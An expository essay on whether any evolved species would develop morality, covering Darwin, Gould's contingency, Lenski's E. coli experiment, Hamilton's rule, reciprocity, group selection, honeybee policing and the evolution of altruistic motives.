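# Would any evolved species develop morality? How contingent human moral concern is

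## What it means to ask whether morality was to be expected

Researchers in biology, psychology and philosophy try to explain how natural selection, a process without foresight, produced animals that help one another, care about one another, and judge some acts right and others wrong. They also ask whether another species with a comparable mind would have morality too, or whether human ancestors acquired it through a series of events that would rarely happen again.

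In *The Descent of Man* (1871, with a second edition in 1874), Charles Darwin thought it "in a high degree probable" that any animal with well-marked social instincts would "inevitably acquire a moral sense or conscience" once its intellect had developed as far, or nearly as far, as the human one. By social instincts he meant the dispositions that lead an animal to enjoy the company of its fellows, feel some sympathy with them and do them services, including the affection between parents and young. His account of how intellect turns these instincts into a conscience has several steps, involving memory, regret, language and habit.

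But Darwin added that an animal of this kind need not acquire the same moral sense as humans, just as various animals seem to have some sense of beauty but admire very different things. As an extreme case, he said that if people grew up under exactly the conditions of hive-bees, unmarried females would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering. He thought the bees would still have a conscience, but that it would approve of different things.

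Two critics soon answered, and Darwin replied to both in the second edition. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick remarked that a superior bee would surely look for a milder solution, implying that intelligence would revise the instincts it started from. Darwin doubted this, pointing to human societies that practised female infanticide. His reply shows that intelligence can leave a harsh custom in place, but not that it always will. Frances Power Cobbe, a religious writer, objected that the example reversed the principles of social duty. Darwin answered that the bees' instincts had arisen for the good of their community, so a bee's duty would serve its society as human duty serves human society.

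Darwin's first claim is about whether a species develops a morality, and his second is about what that morality requires. Someone could accept either claim and reject the other. A person who thinks that reason discovers moral truths might agree that conscience is to be expected but deny that intelligent bees would keep approving of killing their brothers. Another might think conscience was an unlikely accident of primate history but hold that any species that developed a conscience would condemn killing within the group.

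### Four things under one name

The word "morality" also runs together several capacities that need separate explanations.

Helping, which biologists call biological altruism, is behaviour that raises another organism's reproductive success and lowers the helper's own, whatever the motive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* gives the example of a worker honeybee that stings a mammal to defend the hive and dies when her barbed sting tears out of her body.

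Moral concern is caring about another's interests for that other's sake. In an 1880 letter quoted by the Darwin Correspondence Project, Darwin described a case of this, a man who jumps into a river to save a life "without a second's reflexion".

Conscience is the capacity to judge one's own conduct right or wrong and to be moved by that judgement. Darwin came close to this definition in 1874, when he described a moral creature as one that can approve or disapprove of its own conduct. A customer who returns extra change to a shopkeeper because keeping it would be wrong acts from conscience, even if she doesn't care about the shopkeeper.

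Impartial concern is moral concern that does not depend on kinship, group membership or the recipient's ability to repay or retaliate. The encyclopedia's example is a person who reads a letter from UNICEF and sends a cheque for children in Darfur.

Helping, caring, conscience and impartial concern can occur separately. A bee helps, but nothing in her behaviour requires that she cares. A man who sits with a dying friend cares, but does nothing for the friend's reproductive success. A raider may feel guilt over robbing his neighbour and none over burning the next village, so he has a conscience without impartial concern. Evidence about one capacity therefore does not carry over to the others. Helping occurs in many species, which may suggest that it evolves easily, but this does not show whether conscience does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes sympathy and altruism in a creature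 that makes no moral judgements as only "proto-morality".

The encyclopedia also separates the capacity for moral judgement from the content of the judgements, much as Darwin did. The capacity might be an adaptation, a trait that selection favoured for its effects, while people work out the content by reasoning, as they do in physics. Or the capacity might be a by-product of general intelligence, which selection favoured for other reasons, while evolved emotions shape much of what people judge. Both combinations are coherent, and so are mixtures in which some judgements come from reasoning and others from evolved emotions.

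### Why a trait exists and what makes it work

Individuals in a population differ, and their offspring inherit some of the differences. When inherited differences affect how many offspring individuals leave, the variants that lead to more offspring become more common with each generation. This process is called natural selection. An organism's fitness is its reproductive success, or more exactly the reproductive success expected from its traits. Strength and health matter to fitness only so far as they lead to descendants. Selection can act only on the variants that mutation supplies, and mutations arise regardless of whether they would be useful. A useful variant can also vanish because its few carriers happen to die early, and a useless one can spread by chance. Biologists call these chance changes genetic drift.

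There are two ways to explain why an animal does something. An ultimate explanation says why selection favoured the trait. For example, people like fatty food because an appetite for it helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. A proximate explanation gives the mechanism or motive that produces the behaviour, such as the fact that fatty food tastes good to people. Both explanations can be true at once. A mother can feed her baby out of love, with no thought of spreading her genes, even if mothers evolved to love their babies because it helped spread their genes.

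The distinction between ultimate and proximate explanations matters when asking how likely morality was to evolve, because several proximate mechanisms can meet the same selection pressure. Selection may favour defending relatives in both bees and humans, but a bee may do it by reflex and a human out of affection. A good ultimate explanation could therefore show that helping was almost certain to evolve in social animals, yet leave open whether any of them would come to care about those they help.

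### Replaying the tape

In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the tape of life to the distant past, erasing everything that came afterwards, and letting it run again. He expected a radically different living world each time. His evidence was the Burgess Shale, a bed of fossils about 500 million years old whose animals show a far wider range of body plans than living animals do. Most of those lineages died out, and Gould suspected that survival had been more like a lottery than a contest. One of the survivors was *Pikaia*, the first known chordate and possibly an ancestor of all vertebrates. If it had died out too, humans might never have evolved. In the sentence most relevant to morality, quoted in the Bayesian Spectacles blog post *Replaying the Tape of Life*, Gould calls the chance "vanishingly small" that anything like human intelligence would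 appear in the replay.

Gould called this contingency. A trait is contingent when it depends on particular historical conditions that could easily have been otherwise. In *Replaying Life's Tape*, the philosopher of biology John Beatty (2006) distinguishes two meanings of the word. In the first, which he calls unpredictability, evolution can start twice from the same point, in the same environment, and reach different outcomes, because different mutations occur or the same ones occur in a different order. In the second, causal dependence, the outcome depends on where the lineage started. Beatty contrasts this with a marble at the bottom of a bowl, which could have rolled there from anywhere inside the rim and carries no trace of its path. Whales, by contrast, have lost their legs, as a swimming animal might be expected to, but still have a rudimentary pelvis from their four-legged ancestors.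 The two ideas can be combined, so that the earlier states were necessary for the outcome but did not guarantee it.

Gould used both senses. *Replaying Life's Tape - No Miracles Required*, a later essay by Beatty, argues that Gould mainly meant a replay from an identical start, since Gould said that his key experiment began with the Burgess animals intact. The two senses raise different worries about morality. In the first sense, a rerun from the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees might produce no conscience. In the second, the primate line might have been certain to produce one, while an equally clever descendant of octopuses would not develop one.

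Simon Conway Morris, who had worked on the Burgess fossils, replied in 2003 that "the evolutionary routes are many, but the destinations are limited". His argument rests on convergence, the independent evolution of similar traits in separate lineages. His examples in *Evolution: like any other science it is predictable* (Conway Morris, 2010) include the rotary motor that drives the bacterial flagellum. Such motors evolved independently in two major groups of microbes. *Anolis* lizards are a well-studied example of convergence. Each of four Caribbean islands has a short-legged species that lives on twigs and a long-legged species that lives on tree trunks and the ground. No species occurs on more than one island, and the two types evolved separately on each.

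Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, objects that Conway Morris collected such cases informally and did not systematically count the traits that failed to recur. Blount gives more weight to a 2006 survey by Geerat Vermeij, who examined 78 major innovations and judged that 55 had evolved more than once and 23 apparently only once. The 23 are older on average, so evidence of other origins may have been lost for some of them.

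Part of the disagreement is about how specifically to describe the outcome. Short-legged lizards that live on twigs evolved four times, though each particular species of twig lizard evolved only once. Darwin drew a similar distinction about morality. He expected some form of conscience to recur, but he expected what an animal approved of to vary with its way of life, and so not always to match what humans approve of.

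### A replay in the laboratory

Nobody can rerun the evolution of life on Earth, but the microbiologist Richard Lenski found a way to rerun evolution in bacteria. In 1988 he founded twelve populations of *Escherichia coli* from a single clone, identical except for a harmless marker that distinguished six of them from the other six. Every day since then, his group has moved 1% of each population into fresh medium, where a small amount of glucose limits growth. They freeze a sample every 500 generations and can revive the frozen cells later.

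Much of what followed was repeatable. Lenski's review, *What is adaptation by natural selection?* (2017), reports that a typical population gained about 70 per cent in fitness over 50,000 generations, while the fitness of a typical pair of populations differed by only a few per cent. All twelve also evolved larger cells and faster growth on glucose.

The medium also contained plenty of citrate, which *E. coli* cannot use as food when oxygen is present. For more than 30,000 generations no population evolved the ability to use it, although each had gone through billions of mutations. By generation 31,500 one population had the ability, and some 2,000 generations later that population had grown several-fold. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, investigated why it took so long. Citrate use might have needed one extremely rare mutation,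 equally improbable at any time and in any flask, or it might have needed earlier mutations that only this population had accumulated. Frozen samples from earlier generations made it possible to test these explanations. If the mutation was merely rare, cells thawed from any generation should have the same small chance of evolving citrate use again. If earlier mutations were needed, cells from later generations should have a better chance.

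| Replay | Cultures | New citrate users | Generations their parent cells came from | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original conditions, about 3,700 generations | 72 | 4 | 30,500 to 32,500 | 0.0085 |
| Citrate plates, 59 days | 340 | 5 | 32,000 and 32,500 | 0.0007 |
| Citrate plates, 45 days | 2,800 | 8 | 20,000 to 32,000 | 0.08 |

The p-value is the probability of successes coming this late if cells from every generation had been equally likely to succeed. The largest replay gave the weakest result, mainly because one clone from generation 20,000 succeeded twice, but the probability for the three replays together is below 0.0001. No cell from before generation 20,000 produced a citrate user. Further tests brought the number of ancestral cells examined to 8.4 trillion without a success, which puts the ancestor's mutation rate to citrate use below 3.6 in ten trillion per cell per generation.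 Sequencing later showed that the decisive change was a duplication that put a silent citrate transporter gene under the control of a switch that is on when oxygen is present. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues noted in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (2018) that, thirty years into the experiment, still only one of the twelve populations could use citrate.

Minnich and Hovde (2025) dispute this conclusion in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*. They report that with citrate as the only food, their own bacteria evolved to use it within 12 to 100 generations. They used a different strain, K-12, and attribute the long delay in Lenski's experiment to a defect in his strain, which lacks five DNA letters and so cannot recover a by-product of citrate uptake. They argue that if Lenski had started with K-12, the bacteria in all twelve flasks would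 probably have evolved to use citrate quickly. They also calculate that the two mutations his strain needed should occur together about once in 10<sup>14</sup> cells, roughly the number the population had produced.

The objection is strong against any claim that citrate use is hard for *E. coli* in general to evolve. It is weaker against the replays, because a double mutation with a constant probability would not arise more often from later generations. Citrate use also evolves quickly from one ancestral strain and very slowly from another because of five missing DNA bases, which is a fair example of Beatty's causal dependence. The critics have shown that whether citrate use was to be expected depends on the starting point and the strength of selection.

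The experiment shows that repeatable and contingent results can occur side by side, though bacteria are very different from creatures with a conscience, and one experiment cannot establish how often evolution in general repeats itself. All twelve populations became fitter on glucose through steps that were each beneficial. Citrate use depended on earlier changes that selection could not have favoured for their later role in using citrate. We can ask whether each part of morality is more like the fitness gains on glucose or the use of citrate.

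### Expected, given what?

Darwin and Gould need not disagree. Darwin says that conscience was inevitable in an animal that already had social instincts and a human-level intellect. Gould says that human-like intelligence would almost never recur if evolution were rerun, so he doubts that such an animal would appear again.

Suppose that conscience arises only in animals that are both social and highly intelligent. Then the chance that a planet with life ever produces it is a product:

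P(conscience, given life) = P(social animals, given life) × P(high intelligence among them, given social animals) × P(conscience, given both)

The chance that morality evolves can vary widely depending on what is taken as given, as some invented figures show. Suppose that nine in ten planets with life evolve social animals, that one in a thousand of those planets also evolves a social species with human-level intelligence, and that conscience follows in nine out of ten of those cases. The chance of conscience is then about 1 in 1,200 given life, about 1 in 1,100 given social life, and 90 per cent given both social life and high intelligence. A person who calls morality a fluke and one who calls it nearly inevitable could both be using these numbers. The true value of the first figure is uncertain, since, as Blount remarks, a planet inhabited only by microbes seems a viable possibility.

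The choice of conditions can decide the answer. "Social" covers hive-bees, wolf packs and human villages. Adding language to the condition, and then a community that punishes offenders, brings the chance of conscience closer to certainty but makes the claim less informative. For helping, the problem arises even when social life is the only condition, because a social animal in Darwin's sense already does services for its fellows. Asking how likely helping is given social life is therefore close to asking how likely helping is given helping. For impartial concern, the product needs one more factor, because a species could have a fully working conscience and still have no concern for outsiders.

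How probable an outcome is also depends on whether we ask about one cell, one population or a whole planet. Citrate use was extremely improbable for any one cell, but it evolved in one of twelve flasks, and might have evolved in most of them if there had been a thousand times as many cells. A planet has many lineages and a long time for them to evolve. Blount describes a study of bryozoans, small colonial sea animals, in which two innovations did not appear until 22 million and 33 million years after the structure they were built from, yet each then evolved several times. In a case like that, history determines when the outcome occurs, but the outcome was likely all along.

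## How natural selection produces helping

Biologists understand how helping evolves better than they understand the origins of caring, conscience or impartial concern. At first sight, though, natural selection should eliminate helping. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* describes a group of vervet monkeys in which only some members give an alarm call when they see a predator. A monkey that keeps quiet runs less risk of attack and still benefits from the others' calls, so it should leave more offspring, and after enough generations no monkey should call. Serious Science's *Philosopher Jonathan Birch on altruism in amoebas, Hamilton's rule* describes a more extreme case, in which some worker ants seal the nest from the outside at nightfall to keep predators out, cannot get back in, and die of cold.

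Suppose helping reduces the helper's reproductive success by 1 unit and raises the recipient's by 3. Two helpers who meet each gain 2, and two non-helpers gain nothing. When a helper meets a non-helper, the helper loses 1 and the non-helper gains 3. In *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, Nowak (2006) writes these payoffs in general form as b − c, 0, −c and b, where b is the recipient's benefit and c is the helper's loss. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. An individual gets 1 unit more by not helping, whatever the partner does.

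If partners meet at random and a fraction p of the population helps, helpers average 3p − 1 units and non-helpers average 3p. Non-helpers therefore spread until no helpers remain, even though everyone would average 2 units if all helped and 0 if none did. This result assumes that helpers and non-helpers are equally likely to receive help. Costly helping can evolve when helpers are more likely to receive it, which can happen in several ways.

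### Helping relatives

In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton pointed out that a gene can spread by helping copies of itself in other bodies. Relatives are likely to carry such copies because they inherited them from the same ancestors. Hamilton's rule says that selection favours helping when

rb > c

where r is the relatedness of the helper to the recipient. In ordinary sexual species r is 1/2 for full siblings, 1/4 for half-siblings and 1/8 for cousins. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, helping a full sibling pays, since half of 3 is more than 1. Helping a half-sibling (0.75) or a cousin (0.375) does not. The animal need not know any of this. It needs only a habit that sends most of its help to relatives, such as staying near its birthplace and feeding whatever young are there.

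Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams (2014), in *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits*, estimated all three terms of Hamilton's rule for a small woodland bird near Sheffield. Every pair tries to breed, but most nests fail, mainly because of predators. When a nest fails too late in the season for another attempt, some of the failed parents help feed the chicks at another pair's nest. Each additional helper raised a male fledgling's chance of joining the breeding population by about 6 percentage points, which added roughly 0.29 males per brood. Weighted by the helpers' average relatedness to the brood, which was only 0.16, this gain came to 0.0467. Helpers also save the father work, which slightly improved his survival and brought the total to 0.0479. But helping lowered the helper's own chance of surviving to the next season by an estimated 23 percentage points, a loss equivalent to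 0.0287 in offspring. The gain therefore exceeded the loss by about two thirds.

Both sides of the comparison are uncertain. If the number of extra males were at the low end of its 95 per cent confidence interval, the benefit would fall to about 0.019 and Hamilton's rule would not be satisfied. The survival cost is inferred. Helpers survived as often as failed breeders that had no relative to help, and the researchers found a cost only by assuming that many of those failed breeders were weak. If they overestimated the cost, Hamilton's rule is easier to satisfy, but helpers also sacrifice less than the estimate suggests.

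Many of the helpers fed unrelated chicks and gained nothing measurable from it. Hatchwell and colleagues attribute this to the small harm to helpers and large benefit to recipients in this species. The birds recognise kin by calls they learned when young. Such a rule can persist even if it sends some help to the wrong nest, as long as its benefits outweigh its harms on average. Selection for helping relatives can therefore produce some help for non-relatives as a by-product.

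The gains are larger in wild turkeys. Males court in pairs, but only the dominant one mates. Science News' *Why a turkey helps a pal find a mate* reports Alan Krakauer's finding that having a helper gave the average dominant male about six more chicks. If the two males were full brothers, those six chicks would carry, on average, as many of the helper's genes as three chicks of his own.

*Hamilton's rule and the causes of social evolution* (Bourke, 2014) identifies twelve field studies that allowed a test of the rule in wild animals. In ten of them, helping reduced the helper's own reproduction. The benefit to relatives outweighed that loss in five studies, and in three more it did so only in some years or in some group sizes. Helping was neutral in one study. In the last, on a small social bee, the workers lost more than they gained, possibly because queens manipulated them. The balance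 can shift quickly. In one species of paper wasp, females that joined another female's nest benefited in 1978 if the group was small, but not in the drought year of 1977.

Bourke also found that helping is linked to monogamy across species. When parents stay together, their young are full siblings, and an animal is as closely related to a full sibling as to its own offspring. Even a slight advantage in raising young at the parents' nest then makes staying there worthwhile.

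### Helping those who help back

Kinship cannot explain help between unrelated animals. In 1971 Robert Trivers proposed reciprocal altruism, in which an individual helps another that is likely to return the favour. Each act leaves the helper worse off at first, but the habit can benefit it over a lifetime. So by the strict definition, a successful reciprocator makes no sacrifice overall.

The political scientist Robert Axelrod studied the idea with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which the same two players meet again and again. He ran two tournaments between strategies that people had submitted as computer programs. Tit-for-tat, one of the simplest entries, won both. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

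With the same benefit of 3 and cost of 1, and a chance w = 0.9 of another round after each one, the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − w), or 10. Two tit-for-tat players help each other every round, so each gains 2 units per round, or 20 on average over the whole game. Against a player that never helps, a tit-for-tat player loses 1 unit in the first round and then stops helping.

| Total payoff to | Against tit-for-tat | Against a defector |
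|---|---|---|
| A tit-for-tat player | 20 | −1 |
| A defector | 3 | 0 |

A defector that appears in a population of tit-for-tat players gets 3 while everyone else gets 20, so it leaves fewer offspring. In general, tit-for-tat resists defectors when (b − c)/(1 − w) is greater than b, which simplifies to w > c/b. In this example w is 0.9, far above the c/b of 1/3.

Getting started is harder for tit-for-tat. A lone tit-for-tat player among defectors loses 1 in every pairing, while the defectors lose nothing against one another. If a fraction p of the population plays tit-for-tat and pairing is random, tit-for-tat players average 20p − (1 − p) and defectors average 3p. Tit-for-tat does better only when 18p > 1, which means it must already make up more than about 5.6 per cent of the population. Below that level, selection removes it. The general threshold is c(1 − w)/[w(b − c)], which rises steeply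 as relationships get shorter. If w, the chance of another round, is 0.5, tit-for-tat can spread only once it makes up more than half the population.

Cooperation can be stable once it is common and still be unable to spread when it is rare. Two populations with the same costs, benefits and length of relationships could settle permanently in opposite states because one began with a few more cooperators. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism and Group Selection* also lists a population's initial conditions among the factors that determine whether altruism occurs. This dependence on the starting point is contingency in Beatty's sense of causal dependence, and it arises here in a model with no rare mutations or complicated biology.

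A population could cross the threshold by luck. In a population of 100, seven tit-for-tat players are enough, and genetic drift could produce that many. According to Nowak, when selection is weak and the threshold is below one third, a single mutant is more likely to take over than a mutant with no effect on fitness. A threshold of 1/18 is well below one third. But in a population of a million, a mutant with no effect on fitness takes over only one time in a million, so a mutant with a better chance than that may still be very unlikely to take over.

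Clustering is a more dependable way for reciprocity to start. Suppose that tit-for-tat players are very rare, but each meets another in a fraction k of its pairings. If each gains 20 from those pairings and loses 1 in the rest, its average payoff is 20k − (1 − k). The defectors around them get almost nothing, so tit-for-tat spreads once k exceeds 1/21. Axelrod and Hamilton suggested in 1981 that family groups could provide such clusters, since a mutant's close relatives often carry the same mutation. Reciprocity may therefore be much more likely to evolve in animals that already live among kin.

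The stability of tit-for-tat also has limits, and Bendor and Swistak (1995), in *Types of evolutionary stability and the problem of cooperation*, note that researchers have made conflicting claims about it. When there are no defectors, unconditional helpers do just as well as tit-for-tat players, so they can become common by drift, and a defector can then exploit them. Mistakes are also a problem, because one accidental refusal sets off a long run of retaliation between two tit-for-tat players. More forgiving strategies avoid this. In Nowak's account, a generous version of tit-for-tat forgives a defection with probability 1 − c/b, which is two thirds with the numbers used here.

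### Reputation

Direct reciprocity requires the same two individuals to meet repeatedly. In indirect reciprocity, an individual who helps others gains a good reputation, and third parties then help that individual. Indirect reciprocity is also one way partner choice can reward a helper.

Let q be the chance that an individual knows its partner's reputation, and suppose that helpers refuse only those they know to be defectors. Among helpers, a helper typically gets b − c from an encounter, since both sides give. A rare defector gets b only from partners who do not know its reputation, so it averages b(1 − q). Helpers do better when q > c/b, which is again 1/3 in the example. If q is 0.9, a helper gets 2 and a defector averages 0.3. The payoffs have the same proportions as in the repeated game, so helpers who use reputation also have trouble spreading when rare. With q at 0.9, they again have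 to exceed 1/18 of a randomly mixing population.

Indirect reciprocity demands more of the animals. They must watch encounters between others, or learn about them secondhand, and remember the results. They must also distinguish an animal that refuses to help a known defector from one that refuses without such a reason. Otherwise, those that shun defectors damage their own reputations. Nowak thinks that simple forms of indirect reciprocity occur in other animals but that only humans use it in its full complexity, with language to spread gossip. If he is right, large-scale helping based on reputation requires abilities that most social species lack.

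### Competition between groups

Many biologists in the first half of the twentieth century explained helping as good for the group or the species. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, G. C. Williams and John Maynard Smith ended this practice in the 1960s. They argued that selection between groups is weak, and mathematical models seemed to show that it mattered only under narrow conditions. A selfish individual in a group of altruists does better than its companions, so selfishness spreads within the group even if the group suffers.

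Later biologists revived group selection in a more careful form, often called multilevel selection. *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* (Kramer and Meunier, 2016) illustrates it with animals that live in pairs. Each would have 3 offspring if neither helped the other. An altruist gives its partner 4 more offspring and has 1 fewer itself.

| Pair | Offspring of each altruist | Offspring of each non-altruist | Total for the pair |
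|---|---|---|---|
| Two altruists | 6 | none present | 12 |
| One of each | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Two non-altruists | none present | 3 | 6 |

In a mixed pair, the altruist has 2 offspring and the non-altruist has 7, but pairs with more altruists produce more offspring in total. Which effect is stronger depends on how the pairs form. Suppose that half the population are altruists. If they pair at random, altruists average 4 offspring and non-altruists 5, so altruism declines. If three quarters of individuals have a partner of their own type, altruists average 5 and non-altruists 4, so altruism spreads. Altruism spreads whenever more than five eighths of individuals have a partner of their own type. This threshold corresponds to a relatedness of 1/4, which matches Hamilton's rule for a benefit of 4 and a cost of 1.

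Kramer and Meunier report that most biologists regard kin selection and multilevel selection as two ways of dividing up the same evolutionary change, which would explain why the two calculations agree. Kin selection adds an individual's effects on itself to its effects on others, weighted by relatedness, while multilevel selection adds change within groups to change between them. The two are equivalent only if groups do not overlap and a group's fitness means the average fitness of its members, rather than the number of new groups it produces.

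Kin selection theory has nonetheless been bitterly disputed. In 2010 Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and Edward O. Wilson published a severe critique of it in *Nature*. Birch and Okasha (2015) recount that 137 researchers signed a reply accusing the three of misunderstanding evolutionary theory and misrepresenting the evidence. Nowak and his colleagues had claimed that Hamilton's rule "almost never holds", but Birch shows in *Hamilton's Rule and its Discontents* that the two sides often had different versions of the rule in mind. The special version treats b and c as fixed payoffs that add up. It can fail when payoffs don't combine this way, for example when two animals can bring down prey together but neither can do it alone. *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* warns that a field test needs statistical methods able to detect such effects. The general version redefines b and c as statistical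 associations between the behaviour and fitness across the whole population. This version holds far more widely, but its b and c no longer measure what one act of help does for one recipient.

The critics have a good case that the simple rule is an approximation. But they have not shown that helping can evolve when helpers and non-helpers benefit from it equally, and multilevel selection, like kin selection, requires assortment. The dispute therefore makes little difference to estimates of how likely helping was to evolve.

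### Where the help goes

Assortment means that individuals with the same strategy interact more often than they would by chance. Kinship produces it because relatives share genes, and groups produce it when altruists end up in the same groups. Immobile organisms can get it just by growing next to their offspring. In a model where individuals help all their neighbours, Nowak finds that the ratio of benefit to cost (b/c) must exceed the average number of neighbours for selection to favour helping. A benefit of 3 and a cost of 1 would therefore be enough on a ring, where everyone has two neighbours, but not on a square grid, where everyone has at least four.

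Reciprocity also gives helpers a larger share of the help than their share of the population, even when partners meet at random. If half the population plays tit-for-tat in the example above, half of a tit-for-tat player's partners are defectors. But the player helps each defector once and each fellow tit-for-tat player about ten times, so about ten of every eleven acts of help go to others who help. Reputation has the same effect when individuals withhold help from known defectors.

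### Policing among honeybees

Selection can also produce something that looks like a rule and its enforcement. Honeybee workers cannot mate, but they have working ovaries and could have sons, because unfertilised bee eggs develop into males. Only about one male in a thousand is a worker's son, although every worker might be expected to lay eggs, since she is related to her own son by 1/2 and to the queen's son, her brother, by only 1/4.

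The explanation lies in how she is related to the sons of other workers. A male bee has a single set of chromosomes and passes all of it to each daughter. Workers with the same father are therefore related by 3/4, and a worker is related to such a sister's son by half of that, 3/8. Workers with different fathers are related by 1/4, and to each other's sons by 1/8. If the queen has mated equally with n unrelated males, a fraction 1/n of a worker's sisters have the same father as she does. Her average relatedness to other workers' sons is then

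(1/n)(3/8) + (1 − 1/n)(1/8) = 1/8 + 1/(4n)

If the queen mates with one male, a worker's relatedness to her nephews (other workers' sons) is 3/8, compared with 1/4 to her brothers (the queen's sons). With two mates, both are 1/4. With more than two, the worker is less related to her nephews than to her brothers, so as far as relatedness goes, she does better if the colony raises the queen's sons. Honeybee queens mate with 12 males on average, according to *Strength surpasses relatedness*, a study of how colonies choose new queens. With 12 mates, a worker's relatedness to her nephews is about 0.15. Each worker would still do best by laying her own eggs while preventing everyone else from doing so.

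In *Worker policing in the honeybee* (1989), Ratnieks and Visscher tested whether workers prevent other workers from reproducing. They took eggs laid by queens, and eggs laid by workers in queenless colonies, and put both into a third colony. Ratnieks gives the details in a set of lecture slides, *Male Production*. The researchers used forceps to move the eggs into cells sized for males, then checked the comb at intervals. Within an hour, the workers had removed many of the worker-laid eggs and left queen-laid ones in place. Workers in all 15 colonies told the two kinds apart, probably by a chemical mark that queens leave on their eggs.

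Workers also police each other's egg-laying in normal colonies. Visscher (1996), in *Reproductive conflict in honey bees*, estimated from genetic markers that workers lay about 7 per cent of the male eggs in a colony with a queen, though only about one worker in ten thousand lays any. Other workers remove nearly all of these eggs. Policing also seems to deter laying, in the sense that laying no longer benefits workers. Ratnieks reports that, across nine wasp species and the honeybee, fewer workers lay eggs in species where policing destroys more of the workers' eggs.

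Relatedness may not be the only cause of policing. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* (2004) argues that researchers had neglected the cost to the colony when workers reproduce. The journal's synopsis, *Policing Relative Conflicts of Interest in Social Insects* (2004), concludes that workers police to make the colony more efficient and not purely because of relatedness. A larger comparison by Tom Wenseleers and Ratnieks in 2006, which Ratnieks summarises, found policing in all seven species where workers were more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons, but in only 7 of the 34 species where they were not. Relatedness matters a lot, but policing in the latter seven species needs another explanation, and efficiency is a plausible one. In one bumblebee, relatedness gives workers no reason to police. About 85 per cent of its males are workers' sons, according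 to *Workers dominate male production in the neotropical bumblebee Bombus wilmattae*.

Very few honeybee workers reproduce, and workers destroy eggs laid by other workers. An observer could describe this as a law against worker reproduction, enforced by punishment. Darwin imagined bees that thought it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. Real workers rear their brothers, and the eggs they destroy are their nephews, but nothing suggests that they think destroying them is a duty. A worker that responds to the smell of an egg needs no concern for the colony and no idea that laying is wrong. So when another species controls its members' behavior through punishment, that alone is not evidence of a conscience.

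### How general the conditions are

Hamilton's rule applies wherever offspring inherit differences in behaviour and the behaviour affects the reproduction of others. It does not depend on DNA, brains or anything unique to primates. Assortment also arises easily, because in many species the young stay near where they were born. Kramer and Meunier note that cooperation occurs in microbes as well as in the most complex insect societies. Helping is therefore more like the fitness gains on glucose, which all twelve of Lenski's populations made, than like the use of citrate, which evolved in only one.

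Relatives that stay together also compete for the same food and nest sites, so living near relatives does not guarantee help. An extra nephew adds less to an animal's genetic success if he takes a son's place. Long-tailed tits largely avoid this problem because they do not defend territories. Reciprocity requires animals to meet repeatedly and tell partners apart, while reputation requires information about absent individuals to spread. If evolution ran again, some species would probably help their kin, fewer would exchange favours with non-relatives, and fewer still would help strangers to gain a good reputation.

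None of the conditions requires a motive. A bee can meet them by smell, a tit by remembering calls, and a computer program by copying the other player's last move. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that kin selection, reciprocity and group selection might each explain how animals evolved to care about others as well as to help them. But reflex and affection can produce the same help, so selection favours caring only if it changes what the helper does or how others treat the helper.

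## Why a helper would care instead of calculating

To explain moral concern, we have to find something it does better than other motives that could produce the same help. The main rival is calculation. A calculating helper wants only its own benefit, works out each time whether helping will benefit it, and fakes concern whenever others would welcome it. Suppose that its idea of its own benefit matches its genetic success, that it never makes a mistake, that calculating takes no time or energy, and that nobody can detect its motives. This helper would do at least as well as one who really cares, because it would help whenever it benefited from helping and save its effort otherwise. So anyone arguing that selection favours caring has to show that at least one of these assumptions fails.

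Piccinini and Schulz (2018), in *The Ways of Altruism*, doubt that most animals could calculate whether helping is worthwhile. The answer depends on kinship, the chance of a return favour and how others will react. An animal can rarely estimate all of these, let alone combine them, so it has to use shortcuts. The simplest shortcut is an automatic response that involves no desire, like a honeybee's reaction to the smell of a worker's egg. Piccinini and Schulz treat such responses as the default explanation of helping, because they evolved before desires did.

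A desire to help is useful when helping someone is nearly always worthwhile but the right way to help varies. A parent may have to feed a child one day and pull it out of a river the next, and no single reflex covers both. Piccinini and Schulz therefore expect selection to favour an inborn desire for the welfare of offspring, mates and perhaps injured members of the group.

For other companions, a learned desire may work better. Wolves, vervet monkeys and vampire bats live in groups whose members can cheat, leave or join. Which companions an animal benefits from helping may change from one generation to the next but stay fairly stable within its lifetime. An animal that finds it rewarding to help a certain companion can learn from those rewards to want the companion's good for its own sake, without calculating how it will benefit each time.

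Piccinini and Schulz add that a self-interested animal would miss some opportunities to spread its genes. If it counted only its own survival and offspring as benefits, it would see no reason to feed its brother's chicks. They do not claim their argument is conclusive. The argument gives good reason to expect shortcuts, but a desire for another's good is only one possibility, and a self-interested animal could use shortcuts too.

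### A parent's motives

The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson compared the two kinds of motive more closely in *Unto Others* (1998). Their argument was unusual, because most evolutionary arguments about motives are meant to show that altruistic ones are unlikely, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Empirical Approaches to Altruism*.

Sober and Wilson imagined parents who differ only in what they want for its own sake. A hedonistic parent wants only to feel pleasure and avoid pain, and looks after its child because the parent feels good when the child thrives and bad when the child suffers. An altruistic parent wants the child to do well. A third kind of parent wants both.

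They compared these parents on three points. One was whether altruistic desires were available for selection to act on. A hedonistic parent must already form beliefs about how its child is doing, since its feelings have to follow them. An animal that can believe its child is hungry, and can want things, already has what it needs to want the child fed. Another was energy efficiency, and they saw no reason why an additional desire should use much energy.

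Their main point was that caring about the child directly is more reliable than hedonism. A caring parent and a hedonistic parent both have to notice that the child needs help. The hedonist must then also feel bad about it and believe that helping is the best way to feel better. If either of these extra steps fails, the child gets no help. A parent who wants only to end its own distress might walk out of earshot instead.

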